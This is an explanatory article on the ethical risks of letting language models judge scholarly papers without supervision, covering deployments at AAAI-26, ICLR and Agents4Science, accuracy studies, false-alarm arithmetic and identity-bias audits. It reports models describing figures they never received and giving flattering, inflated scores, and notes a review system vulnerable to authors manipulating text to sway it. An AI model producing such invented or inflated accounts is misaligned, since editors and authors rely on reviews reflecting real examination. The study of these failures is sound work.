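# Ethical risks of letting language models judge scholarly work without human supervision

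## What does it mean for a language model to judge a paper without supervision, and where does it happen?

In peer review, journals, conferences and research funders ask specialists to assess research before publishing or funding it. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt, can now write such an assessment for less than a dollar. Some venues officially run models on submissions, and many reviewers use them on their own initiative, sometimes against the rules. A model's judgement is unsupervised when it takes effect without a competent person having read the paper and checked the assessment. This can happen because the organisers designed the process that way or because the person responsible for reading the paper did not read it.

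### How peer review works

After authors submit a manuscript, a journal's editors or a conference's organisers may reject it immediately (desk rejection). Otherwise they send it to a few reviewers, who work on similar questions and are usually unpaid. Each reviewer comments on the paper's strengths and weaknesses and, at most computer science conferences, gives it a score. Reviewers know who the authors are under single-blind review but not under double-blind review. The authors can often reply to the reviews. Then a more senior researcher, the editor at a journal or the area chair at a conference, weighs the reviews. The area chair writes a meta-review, which summarises the reviews and recommends a decision, and the conference's organisers make the final decision.

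Most of the evidence on AI reviewing comes from computer science, where conferences do much of what journals do in other fields. They review full papers, and a conference paper is often the final published form of the work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2026 it received 24,661 papers from 76,159 authors and accepted 26.6% of the papers. It had 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs, with 251 senior area chairs above them and four programme chairs at the top. These decisions affect who gets hired and funded. Acceptance at a top AI conference can change a person's career (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*), and a rejection delays publication by months even if the next venue takes the paper.

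Submissions have grown much faster than the supply of people able to judge them. ICML's submissions have nearly quadrupled in three years, from 6,538 in 2023. ACL Rolling Review (2026), which organises reviewing for the main conferences on language technology, counted about 17,000 submissions in its May 2026 cycle, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. In a statistics blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica (2026) describes how noisier decisions encourage people to submit sloppy papers in the hope of getting lucky, and how these papers add to the load that made the decisions noisy.

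### How a model produces a review

The simplest AI-generated review takes one request. Somebody uploads the paper, usually as a PDF, with written instructions that explain what the venue looks for, which headings the review should have and what the points on the rating scale mean. The model writes the review one fragment of text at a time, each time calculating which fragment is likely to come next given the paper, the instructions and what it has already written. The result looks like an ordinary reviewer's report, with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and, if the instructions ask for one, a score.

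A language model produces a score such as 6 out of 10 the same way it produces the prose, by picking text that is likely to come next, without separately measuring the paper's merit. The wording of the instructions therefore matters a good deal. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, reports that giving a model a conference's official guidelines can bring its scores closer to the human average, while rigid additive scoring rules work less consistently. More elaborate systems split the review into stages, let the model run code or search the web, and have it criticise its own draft.

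In an AI-assisted review, by contrast, a person writes the review and uses a model for part of the work, such as polishing the English or explaining an unfamiliar method.

### Four degrees of supervision

Whether anyone supervises the model depends on what people do with its output. Wang and colleagues rank deployments by how much authority the software receives. Feedback that only the authors see has the least, followed by help for reviewers, an additional official review, and finally scoring, triage and meta-reviews, which are closest to the decision. They warn that good performance at one level does not justify use at the next.

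Ranking the arrangements by what the humans do gives roughly the same order as theirs, but it separates cases that look identical in the official record. In the most closely supervised arrangement, a person checks every judgement before it takes effect. In a looser one, the model's review is considered alongside reviews by people. Under nominal supervision, a person signs off on the model's judgement without examining it. In the least supervised arrangement, the model's output alone decides the outcome. The last two are both unsupervised judgement, whatever the venue calls them.

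Some tools fall outside this scale because the people deciding never receive a judgement from the model. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, offered authors automated comments on their drafts from Google's Paper Assistant Tool. The comments were private to the authors and played no part in the review. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a tool that comments on the reviewer's draft and has no access to the paper. It flags criticisms that are vague or break the reviewing guidelines, and the reviewer can ignore it. The ICLR conference tried something similar on a larger scale in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, a model gave suggestions on 18,946 review reports, and reviewers then revised 5,031 of those reports.

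### A person checks each rejection: the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a funder in Barcelona, screens biomedical grant proposals by algorithm before specialists see them. In the foundation's own account, Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe a system that detects immature proposals and suggests their removal to a human overseer. In one round, according to Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, three algorithms trained on past successful applications flagged 122 of 714 proposals as having a low chance of success. Two human reviewers then checked the flagged proposals and restored 46, leaving 76 rejected.

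The reviewers overruled the algorithms in 38% of cases, so they were doing more than clicking "approve", which an organisation chart could not have shown. Without them, 46 applicants would have lost their chance of a full review because of a judgement that a human reader rejected. It is harder to say whether the remaining 76 should have been rejected. Only 34 of the 638 proposals that went on to specialist review won funding, so most of the 76 would probably have failed anyway, but nobody can tell which ones.

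### One input among several: the AAAI-26 pilot

The largest official use of AI reviews so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose review process ran from August to November 2025. Initial submissions had risen in a year from about 15,000 to more than 30,000, and the organisers had to recruit over 28,000 committee members. AAAI (2025) announced in advance that model-written reviews would supplement human expertise and not replace it. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones.

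The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and AAAI told its reviewers that only humans would decide which papers advanced to the second phase. But senior committee members could read the AI review while deciding, and authors could reply to it only if their paper advanced. A mistaken criticism in an AI review could therefore contribute to a rejection before the authors could correct it, as could a mistaken criticism in a human review.

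The system ran on GPT-5, then OpenAI's most capable available model, and worked as follows:

- Software converted each PDF into structured text as well, because in early tests the model had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF.
- The model then examined the paper in five stages: the story (whether the problem, the claimed gap and the evidence fit together), the presentation, the evaluations, the correctness of the mathematics and algorithms, and the significance.
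- It could run Python code during the evaluations and correctness stages, and search the web for related published work during the significance stage.
- It compiled the findings into a draft, reread the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual problems, and wrote a final version.

All the reviews were ready in less than 24 hours. They cost less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor. The organisers kept the exact prompts secret so that authors could not tailor their papers to the prompts.

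Human checking of the output was limited. The organisers inspected an early batch, covering 30% of the papers, before letting the system finish the rest. A second model then checked every review for offensive language, possible bias, clues to the authors' identity and missing sections, and people examined the reviews it flagged. This model did not have the papers, so it could not have detected that a review misdescribed one. The organisers also checked all 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found one error, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue. They relied on the human reviewers and chairs, who had both the paper and the AI review, to catch errors of substance.

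Biswas and colleagues then collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. Each response rated one review, human or AI, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, and all nine differences were statistically significant. The table gives their five largest advantages and their three shortcomings.

| What respondents rated | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
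|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors accurately | better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | better by 0.61 |
| Suggestions for improving the presentation | better by 0.54 |
| Suggestions for improving the research design | better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | worse by 0.38 |
| Making technical errors of their own | worse by 0.22 |
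| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | worse by 0.11 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would likely have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

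In the 320 usable written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. They also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors, misreadings and a shallow grasp of the particular research area. Some worried that the reviews could mislead decision-makers, or that authors would start writing for the model.

These results are encouraging for using AI reviews alongside human ones, with some reservations. People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews were written by AI. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the two sets of ratings came from different mixes of people. Biswas and colleagues did compare the groups separately, and authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors may well have been kinder to AI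 reviews because these carried no score and could not formally count against them. Area chairs, whose recommendations matter most, gave only 25 of the 5,834 responses.

In a separate test that did not depend on opinion, the team had a model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference and ran the review system on the altered versions. The final reviews identified 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt with no stages. The system did best on correctness, at 76%, and worst on significance, at 45%, which fits the respondents' complaints. In some cases the significance stage found the planted error but the final review left it out.

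### A person signs: AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026

Everyone knew which review the model had written at AAAI-26, but at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in the same season, people had to guess. ICLR publishes its reviews, and in November 2025, after authors complained, the company Pangram ran its commercial AI-text detector on all of them. Pangram's report, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), stated that 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews, which covered 19,490 papers, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Using Pangram's labels, Baumann and colleagues found 8,015 papers with at least one human review and at least one AI review.

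Pangram sells the detector, so the detector's accuracy needs a closer look. The version Emi used sorts text into five classes, from fully human-written through light, medium and heavy editing to fully AI-generated. As a control, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before chatbots were in general use. It wrongly labeled about one in 10,000 of those reviews as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. At that rate, about eight of the 75,800 reviews would be wrongly labeled as heavily edited. Emi also cites outside studies that support Pangram's detector in general, and Baumann and colleagues say they validated the ICLR labels before relying on them.

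The control does not test human-written reviews polished by a chatbot, because reviewers in 2022 were not using chatbots this way, as many now do. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently classed human text polished by a model as machine-written. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu et al., 2026) also found it difficult to identify AI-generated text in individual reviews. ICML 2026 provides a rough cross-check. Among reviewers there who were forbidden to use LLMs at all, 77.5% of those who answered an anonymous survey said they had complied, yet Pangram classed only 52.2% of the reviews written under that rule as human-written. Some reviewers may have concealed their use, and those who broke the rule may have been less inclined to answer. The rule also allowed grammar checkers, which could leave traces that Pangram detects.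 The 21% figure is a reasonable estimate for the conference as a whole but a poor basis for accusing any individual.

It is also an estimate of who wrote the text, while the ethical question is who judged the paper. A reviewer could study a paper for a day, reach a verdict and then have a model write it up. Emi argues that many reviewers did not work this way, because scores rose with the amount of AI text in the review, and the average should have stayed the same if reviewers had used models only for wording. But reviewers who rely on models may be more generous, or may have reviewed better papers. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study of ICLR 2024 that compared reviews of the same paper and still found the AI-assisted ones slightly more lenient. Differences in paper quality can't explain that result, though more generous reviewers still could.

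The most direct evidence comes from a survey of ICML 2026 reviewers by Kim and colleagues. One group of reviewers could use models to understand papers and polish text, but not to assess quality, list strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. In the survey, 36.5% of that group reported at least one prohibited use. A reviewer can ask a model for a paper's weaknesses without accepting whatever it returns, so the share who gave only nominal supervision must be smaller, but the practice is clearly not confined to a few reviewers.

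ICLR let reviewers use LLMs, and responded to the complaints by restating that they must disclose this use and are responsible for the model's output. ICML went further and rejected 497 papers after catching reviewers who had broken a ban they had agreed to. Neither conference's organisers had intended a model to judge papers. AAAI-26 labelled its official AI reviews and left out scores, whereas the unofficial ones at ICLR included scores and counted as the opinions of human experts.

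### The model alone decides: Agents4Science 2025

Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, set out to use AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Its organisers, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, wanted to study openly what researchers were already doing in private. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the organisers desk-rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6, using the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines. The organisers had first adjusted the models' instructions so that their scores on old ICLR papers correlated as well as possible with the human scores.

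The 79 papers with an average score of 4.0 or more went to human experts, who reviewed them without seeing the models' reviews. The human organisers then considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers. The 174 papers with lower averages were eliminated on the models' scores, and no human expert reviewed them. This is unsupervised judgement in the strict sense, but it is easy to miss because humans made every decision to accept.

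The outcome for those 174 papers depended heavily on which models the organisers had picked. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. The average paper would have passed if Gemini had been the only judge, but would have fallen far short if GPT-5 had been. On the 79 papers that experts also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human score by 0.91 points on average, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73, which is more than half the scale. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had shown only their favourable results. The models also caught real faults, including a statistic that differed between the text and a table.

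Experts saw only the papers that the models had passed, so the conference produced no information about good papers that the models had rejected. Any venue that lets a model screen submissions first will have the same gap unless it sends some of the rejected papers to human readers. Agents4Science told authors in advance that there would be no rebuttal or revision stage, so they could not contest a rejection. It did make all the reviews public and let authors submit the same paper elsewhere, so a wrong rejection did them little harm. The same procedure would do much more harm at ICML or ICLR.

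### Newer deployments

Few venues have given a model comparable power to reject papers, but models are now used in more parts of the process. Baumann and colleagues note that ICLR 2026 used LLMs to screen papers before review, and they complain that conferences rarely disclose such automation. The journal TMLR has used models to look for flaws in submissions. The newsletter Scalene (2025) reported that the medical journal NEJM AI has a fast track that combines human and AI review and handles selected papers within seven days. Among preprints, which authors post online before any review, the clearest large-scale case is an experiment in which no decision depended on the AI feedback. Wang and colleagues describe this randomised trial on 31,020 manuscripts from the preprint server arXiv, in which AI feedback to the authors raised the share who revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the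 control group.

Funders are exploring more consequential uses. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, has seen applications rise by 80% since 2018. According to Scalene, UKRI has given a research team access to data on nearly 2,000 past applications to test whether AI tools can predict reviewers' scores and funding recommendations. Accurate predictions would make automated triage tempting, but they would show only that a model can reproduce past decisions, including any flaws in them.

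The organisers of AAAI's pilot said further study was needed, and a follow-up took place at EMNLP 2026, a major conference on language technology. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026), a notice for participants, describes a study that compares peer-review reports written by LLM tools for usefulness and factual accuracy, to help EMNLP, AAAI and other conferences refine their practice. Taking part in the survey was voluntary and did not affect decisions. ACL Rolling Review describes the initiative as providing authors with AI-generated feedback, which would make it closer to private advice than to judgement. The organisers do not appear to have published results as of early December 2026.

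Unsupervised judgement raises three ethical concerns besides error. The first is bias, since a model may favour or penalise certain authors or kinds of paper for reasons unrelated to quality, and may do so at every venue that uses it. The second is confidentiality, since someone must give the model the text of an unpublished paper, often by sending it to an outside company's computers. The third is accountability, since an author whose paper is wrongly rejected may find nobody who has read it, can explain the decision and can change it.

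## How accurate are language models as judges of research?

A reviewer writes comments to help authors improve a paper, looks for errors, and rates the paper's quality, usually with a score or a recommendation. Researchers have tested language models on all three tasks, and people often cite a good result on one as if it applied to the others. Models currently do best at writing comments and worst at deciding which work deserves publication, which is the decision that unsupervised judgement leaves to them.

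### How reliable human reviewers are

Human peer review is the natural standard of comparison, but it is inconsistent. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 882 submissions, about a tenth of the total, to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers, compared with about 35% if each had accepted the same share of papers at random. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A model that disagrees with a conference's decisions on a quarter of its papers may therefore be doing no worse than a second human committee would.

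Human reviewers also miss many errors. In an experiment at the British Medical Journal, published in 2008, researchers inserted nine major methodological errors into a paper and sent it to 607 reviewers, who found fewer than three on average. Some reviewers also object to faults that do not exist. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) examined reviews segment by segment and traced many of the deficient human comments to misunderstanding, such as complaining that information was missing when the paper contained it. Other comments showed that the reviewer did not know the field well enough, possibly because growing conferences have to recruit less qualified people.

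### Writing useful comments

The strongest evidence in favour of models comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, in which two Harvard researchers, King and Worthington (2026), compare a model with human reviewers working under unusually good conditions. The papers came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before journal submission. The study covered 124 submissions and 134 human reviews, as ten papers had two reviews each. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their rapidPeer review as high or very high quality, and former journal editors said the rapidPeer reviews were among the best they had seen.

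Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, reviewed every paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the anonymised manuscript and the same instructions as the human reviewers, but had no tools. In the tuned condition, it received instructions written for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5, made by a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. According to Turner's (2026) summary, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, the AI review won every comparison. GPT-5.5 made these overall rankings without seeing the papers. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when King and Worthington repeated the exercise with the manuscript included, the AI review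 still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that a model had written one review in each pair, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

Models may prefer the way other models write. But the AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and also among reviews of similar length. Still, a near-perfect record probably means that GPT-5.5 was favoring something almost every AI review had, such as broad coverage, and it is hard to know how much that matters to an author. The editors' preference is better evidence, but it rests on very few papers. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author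 or a dedicated reviewer would, and so could not judge the scientific depth of the comments. The figure for incorrect claims is less open to this objection, because King and Worthington checked the claims against the manuscripts.

The experiment did not measure whether the AI comments led to better papers, or how research as a whole would change if journals switched to AI reviewing. It also contained no verdicts to compare, because RapidPeer tells its reviewers to concentrate on helping the author rather than on whether the paper suits a particular journal. King and Worthington discuss journal policy, but their data cannot show that a model would accept the right papers.

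King and Worthington describe two smaller comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles at BMJ Open, a medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were which. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher on five of seven criteria.

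Results are more mixed when authors and specialists, rather than AI models, judge AI-generated reviews. Li found about 20 studies of such reviews, many of which used a model as the judge. In one of the few that asked authors, they rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, but authors in the AAAI-26 survey leaned towards the AI reviews. Carnegie Mellon University's CMU Paper Reviewer project had expert scientists assess each comment. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, which is a harder test than matching the average reviewer.

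### Finding errors

Researchers usually test error detection by planting mistakes in real papers, so that they know what a reviewer should find. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The errors included numbers in the abstract that no longer matched the results table, conclusions that contradicted the rest of the text, and descriptions of figures that contradicted the figures. Alharbi verified that a reader could detect each error from the manuscript. Two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also instructed, in one added sentence, to cross-check the paper's claims.

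Giving the models the figures made them worse at finding errors and led them to give higher scores. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are older open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. They are far weaker than the model King and Worthington used, so Alharbi's detection rates are weak evidence of how well the best AI reviewers now available would do. Asking for errors directly probably helps other models too. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, cites a 2023 study in which models did poorly at finding flaws during a general review and better when someone asked specifically for errors. A person who uploads a paper and types "review this" is therefore likely to get a weaker check for errors.

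More recent models vary widely in how many errors they find. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared complete reviewing systems on planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Two open-weight systems built to review machine learning papers found less than 3% of the errors even in that field. On the astrophysics papers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 40.7%, and the best system, Skepthical, found about 71%.

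The percentage of errors a model catches depends heavily on how difficult the testers made them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in psychology papers, ten per paper, covering statistics, measurement and causal reasoning. The first set was too basic to tell leading models apart, so the researchers made subtler errors, partly by deleting important information. The same model could score high on the first set and much lower on the second. Different models also caught different errors, which is an argument for using several.

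*Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) shows that system design matters as well as the choice of model. Its system analyzes the manuscript in detail before writing anything. It detected planted logical contradictions at a high rate but remained vulnerable to authors who manipulate their text to influence it.

To vouch for a paper, a referee needs to find every serious problem in it, which is much harder than finding most of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, includes a test on 200 mathematical papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 11 models tested, found every issue in 46% of the papers. It found and correctly described every issue, including its severity, in only 12% of the papers. Together, the 11 models found 90% of the issues, and none found the other 72.

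The best current systems probably find more planted errors than a typical human reviewer. Reviewers at the British Medical Journal found less than a third, though these were different errors in a different kind of paper. A venue could reasonably use such a system to look for mistakes that people then verify. There is less support in these figures for taking a lack of reported mistakes as proof that a paper is sound.

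### Giving a score or a verdict

The models Alharbi tested almost completely failed to give better papers higher scores. Human reviewers had given the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10, the borderline ones 5.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. This is an extreme case of rating compression, in which scores crowd into a narrow range.

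Alharbi also had a model act as editor, reading the manuscript and the reviews and deciding whether to accept. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a simple rule that accepts any paper with an average score of at least 6. Since the models' scores were nearly all above 6, that rule would have accepted almost every paper.

An earlier study, *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025), found the same generosity in nine other open-weight models, which scored papers 3 to 5 points higher than human reviewers did on a 10-point scale. The models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had rated 3 or lower, but by about one point or less on papers rated 7 or higher. A reviewer who gave every paper an 8 would produce the same pattern, so the smaller error doesn't show that the models could recognise good papers. *All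 Accept No Reject* (2026), a paper from a conference on human-computer interaction, also describes a "yes-bias" in the models it tested.

Hamroun found nearly the opposite. The four models each reviewed the same 200 published articles, which had no planted flaws, and 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The least severe model did so for 17.5% of the articles. The most severe did so for all of them, so its recommendations didn't help an editor tell which articles were better.

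*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026), one of the newest studies, reports the best result for models as scorers. It compared models with recorded human judgements on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But many reviews and decisions from those years are public, and the models' training data may include some of them. Human reviewers also agree with each other so little that matching them is a modest achievement. Conferences combine several reviews to make up for this disagreement, but eight models together scored papers only as well as two or three humans, and they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Mueller advises against letting a panel of models score papers without a human involved.

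*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, found that a model's verdict helps predict whether a paper will be published, even after controlling for the authors' publication records and school rankings. Memory of the outcomes does not seem to explain this, since the model reported no knowledge of the outcome for 90% of the papers. The predictive value came from its judgements of whether the analysis was correct. Telling the model that importance was what mattered did not make its verdicts more informative, and a newer model had the same limitation. Selective journals turn away many papers that are correct but not important enough, so a judge that can assess only correctness will get many of those decisions wrong.

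*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement more directly, using proposals for AI safety research instead of finished papers. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. In the final test, the model has to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs about which the researchers had strong preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the test in November with newer models. Two of them scored close to chance and one scored below it.

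With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a result by ten percentage points in either direction. So the rerun does not show that newer models have become worse, and even the 60% is only weak evidence of any skill. But the rerun gives no sign that newer models have improved at this task as they have in mathematics and programming, where a computer or an expert can check the answer.

### Why the results conflict

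King and Worthington's results and Hamroun's can both be right. A model that reads every page and comments on everything will produce a longer and more useful list of improvements than most people. The same model may recommend major revision for an excellent paper, because it can always suggest another change. Thoroughness helps an author who is free to ignore the minor points, but it can do damage when an editor treats the number of criticisms as a measure of quality.

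Hamroun's way of counting harsh reviews may also make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Good journals commonly ask for major revisions before they accept a paper, and published papers can still have serious faults, so some of the models' complaints may have been justified. However, the models read the final versions, which the authors had already revised to address the original reviewers' objections. The gap between 17.5% and 100% is harder to explain away, because it comes from different models reading the same articles. At Agents4Science, Gemini's average score was also almost twice GPT-5's on the same submissions. Leniency depends so much on the model and its instructions that it makes little sense to call language models in general lenient or harsh.

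The amount of reasoning a model does also affects the quality of its reviews. King and Worthington ran a strong model at its highest reasoning setting, which makes it work longer before answering. A hurried reviewer who pastes a paper into whatever chatbot is open may get a review closer to those in Alharbi's study, and the editor who receives it can't easily tell which kind of review it is.

The human baseline also differs between studies. King and Worthington used well-paid experts, the BMJ Open study used the journal's own reviewers, and Alharbi's and Hamroun's detection rates have no human baseline. A detection rate of 60% would be disappointing if careful experts found 90% of the same flaws, but impressive if they found 30%.

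### A worked example of false alarms

Studies that plant errors in papers usually report how many of those errors a model found, but often leave out how many good papers it wrongly criticised. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* acknowledges that its own test has this gap. A venue that uses a model to screen papers needs both numbers.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 100 have a serious flaw and 900 are sound. A model flags 60% of the flawed papers and 75% of the sound ones. It flags 735 papers, of which only 60, or 8%, are flawed. If the conference rejects every flagged paper, it turns away 675 sound papers and still lets 40 flawed ones through. Rejecting 735 papers at random would work better, since it would remove about 74 of the flawed ones.

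The two rates are close to the best model's detection rate and the average share of harsh recommendations in Hamroun's study. No single model produced both, and a recommendation of major revision is milder than a rejection. A model this critical would probably also flag many of the flawed papers for the wrong reasons, which would raise the 60%. But even if it flagged every flawed paper, only 100 of its 775 flags, or 13%, would be on flawed papers. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more flawed papers. The table shows this for the same 1,000 papers, with the model still catching 60 of the 100 flawed ones.

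| Share of sound papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Share of all flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 675 | 8% |
| 25% | 225 | 21% |
| 5% | 45 | 57% |

Even in the last row, more than two in five flagged papers are sound. Sound papers far outnumber flawed ones in this example, so a small error rate among them produces nearly as many flags as a good detection rate among the flawed ones. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time if a competent person reads each flagged paper, but it harms the author if the flag decides the outcome.

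Developers can reduce false alarms by making a system more selective. On the CMU project's benchmark of 78 papers, the project's own reviewer made 4.7 points per paper, 95.5% of them valid by the benchmark's standard. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer made 11.1 points per paper, 59.8% of them valid. A system that makes fewer points will usually miss more problems, so someone has to decide whether missed problems or false alarms are worse.

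### Why these errors are an ethical matter

Choosing how strict a model judge should be is partly a moral decision, because different mistakes harm different people. A strict setting harms researchers whose work is sound, who may lose a job or a grant over a fault their paper does not have, while a lenient one harms readers who rely on flawed results, including doctors and their patients in clinical medicine. An engineer can measure how many mistakes of each kind a setting produces, but those measurements can't determine how many wrongly rejected authors are acceptable for each flawed paper kept out of print. Authors and patients usually have no say in the decision.

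Unfounded criticism burdens authors even when it does not lead to rejection. Journals normally require authors to answer every point a reviewer raises, and Li describes a review in which AI had generated more than 30 points. Authors have to spend days answering such a list, including points that nobody who had read the paper properly would have raised.

A review also implies that somebody examined the work. When a model describes a figure it never received, as Alharbi's models often did, the review misleads the editor about the basis for its judgement. A human reviewer who invented the contents of a figure would be committing misconduct. The model does not intend to deceive, but anyone who submits or acts on its review without checking it passes a false account to people who have good reason to trust it.

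Authors can reasonably expect a venue to find out how often its method of judging papers goes wrong before using it to reject their work. They have no right to an infallible judge, and human reviewers make many mistakes too. Organisers can test a model fairly easily by running it on old submissions and planting errors in some of them. A venue that skips this test, or knows the results and lets the model decide anyway, is choosing to expose authors to a risk it could have measured and reduced.

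## Does it matter to the model who wrote the paper?

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines impartiality in peer review as applying the same criteria in the same way to every submission. A model with identity bias violates this standard because it assesses the same paper differently when the name or institution on it changes. Most experiments find that language models rate a paper higher when it seems to come from a prestigious institution, though the effect is usually small and varies a lot between models. The effects of gender are weaker, sometimes favoring men and sometimes women. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced.

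### How to test a model for identity bias

To test a model for identity bias, researchers give it the same paper many times and change only the author's name or institution. They use the same paper because papers from famous and obscure universities may differ in quality, so comparing their scores would not reveal bias. They repeat the test because a model's answers vary somewhat from run to run. If the scores still differ consistently, the change of name or institution must be the cause.

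The method comes from hiring studies, in which researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. An employer would notice the same application arriving fifty times, so those studies need many different applications. A model doesn't remember earlier requests when each is sent separately, so researchers can submit the same paper to it thousands of times.

Audits of this kind imitate single-blind review, which most economics journals use. They also apply when a reviewer uploads a copy of the paper that shows the authors' names. They don't directly measure what happens at a double-blind conference such as ICLR.

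### Nine models and sixteen universities

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to an author's institution, gender, seniority and publication record. It used 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. Nine models reviewed every paper, each time with one invented author attached. The author worked at one of eight higher-ranked universities, such as MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua, or one of eight lower-ranked ones, such as Savannah State University in the United States and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. Each university appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, which gave 256 comparisons between higher-ranked and lower-ranked universities for every paper.

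All nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities, though most comparisons ended in a tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. For accepted papers, it gave the higher-ranked university the better score in 25.2% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%.

To see whether this could change decisions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold for four of the models, based on their scores for papers without any author details. Adding an author from a lower-ranked university pushed 17.5% of accepted papers below Gemini's threshold, but adding one from a higher-ranked university also pushed 10.3% below it. So much of the drop came from adding any author at all, and only the difference of about seven percentage points reflects the university's rank. For the other three models, this difference was between four and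 six points.

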